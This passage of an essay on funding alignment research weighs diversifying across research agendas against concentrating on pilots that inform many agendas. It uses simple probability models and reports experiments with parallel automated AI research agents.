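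In a simple version of the model, two competing teams each choose a project on a line from 0 to 1, and each project either succeeds or fails. Suppose a project's chance of success is 40% at the midpoint and falls by 0.8 times the squared distance from it. Suppose also that the correlation between the projects is 1 minus the distance between them, and that a team earns three times as much from a success its rival doesn't match as from a shared one. The chance of at least one success is highest when the correlation is 0.50, but teams maximizing their own earnings choose projects with a correlation of 0.71. This raises each team's chance of success from 35% to 38% but lowers the chance that at least one succeeds from 46.4% to 45.1%.

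The loss is small with these numbers, and it arises because teams are rewarded for successes they share with a rival. If a shared success earned nothing, each team would choose what is best for society, because it could earn something only by succeeding where its rival failed. A grant-maker could move in that direction by giving less credit for repeating what another team is already doing. This would be a mistake where results are unreliable and need independent confirmation, which Dasgupta and Maskin explicitly leave out of their argument.

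Bhattacharya and Mookherjee (1986), in *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development*, find that neither firms nor society care about correlation for its own sake. This conflicts less with Dasgupta and Maskin than it seems to, because they agree that risk-neutral teams would choose the least correlated projects available if those cost no more and were no less likely to succeed. Their result therefore depends on unusual projects costing more or being less likely to succeed. That is plausible in alignment, where an established agenda has shared tools, test models and experienced supervisors. But their model has a single round with no learning between projects, so it supports diversity as insurance and does not address the value of correlated pilots.

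### Parallel researchers in practice

Two experiments with AI research agents come close to testing diversity directly. Wen and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The agents shared findings and code, and an automatic score measured how much of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a perfectly supervised strong model each method closed. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, each agent received a slightly different and deliberately vague prompt so that they would not all pursue nearly identical ideas. Agents given distinct starting directions improved faster and reached higher final scores than agents without them, which soon converged on a few methods such as self-training.

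Exploring more widely did not seem to help the agents in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). Teams of five agents worked on each of ten problems, including deception and sycophancy. How widely the agents explored did not correlate with their performance, and their scores kept rising while the variety of their ideas stayed flat or declined slightly. Starting a run from one idea by an experienced human researcher didn't help either.

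The findings conflict less than they appear to. Wen and colleagues varied how far apart the agents' starting points were. Chen and colleagues' comparison with human ideas changed who chose a run's direction, not how varied the directions were, and their other finding is a correlation across problems. Chance may also explain part of the difference Wen and colleagues found, because they compared one team of nine with another on a single dataset. I expect assigned directions to matter most when researchers would otherwise start from the same place, as copies of one model do.

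Neither experiment's results transfer easily to a funder choosing between interpretability and ELK. The agents saw a score soon after each attempt and could copy whatever worked. Chen and colleagues chose their problems partly because public benchmarks can measure success, and they contrast those problems with scalable oversight and ELK, where supervision is hard. Without quick scores, a team that starts in the wrong place has no obvious sign that it should change direction.

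### The case for work that informs many agendas

The opposite policy is to concentrate early money on projects whose results are relevant to many agendas. A finding about readable representations can improve every later decision on interpretability and white-box ELK, and a finding about how alignment training generalises would be relevant to six of the seven techniques that Dung and Mai examined. If the funder spread the same money over unrelated agendas, each result would inform only one decision.

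Under this policy, the funder can choose pilots for their correlation with the candidates, and then choose techniques that are unlikely to fail together. Suppose the funder will eventually back two techniques, needs at least one to work, and can first run a pilot. The pilot and every technique each have a 30% chance of working. If the pilot succeeds, the chance for each technique it informs rises to 72%, and if it fails, that chance falls to 12%. The techniques are linked only through the pilot's result.

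| What the pilot informs | Unrelated techniques also available | Chance that at least one chosen technique works |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Two | 51.0% |
| One technique | Two | 59.8% |
| Two techniques | Two | 63.3% |
| Two techniques | One | 54.5% |

When the pilot succeeds and informs two techniques, the funder backs both. Their outcomes were correlated only because both depended on the fact the pilot tested, so once that fact is known, they no longer tend to fail together. If the funder had committed to the same two techniques without a pilot, the chance of success would have been 43.4%, lower than for two unrelated techniques.

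The pilot in the last row informs more techniques than a pilot that informs only one, but it does worse. After a failure, the funder needs two unrelated techniques to fall back on, and this pilot leaves only one, while the narrower pilot leaves two. The unrelated techniques serve the same purpose as the outside option did earlier.

The pilot also has to cost much less than a third unrelated technique, which would raise the chance of success to 65.7%, more than any pilot in the table. The pilot that informs one technique is worth about as much as adding a third technique with an 18% chance of working, and the pilot that informs two is worth about as much as adding one with a 25% chance.

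Concentrating on informative work is right while most of the money is still uncommitted, provided that reliable results will arrive before the funder commits it and that unrelated alternatives are nearly as good. Spreading money over dissimilar approaches is right when the funder must soon fix the final set, one working technique would be enough, and the budget can give each approach a real chance. Short timelines favour spreading, because a pilot can't inform a decision that has already been made. A funder that expects much larger budgets later has more reason to pay for learning now, even if the projects it funds would all fail together.
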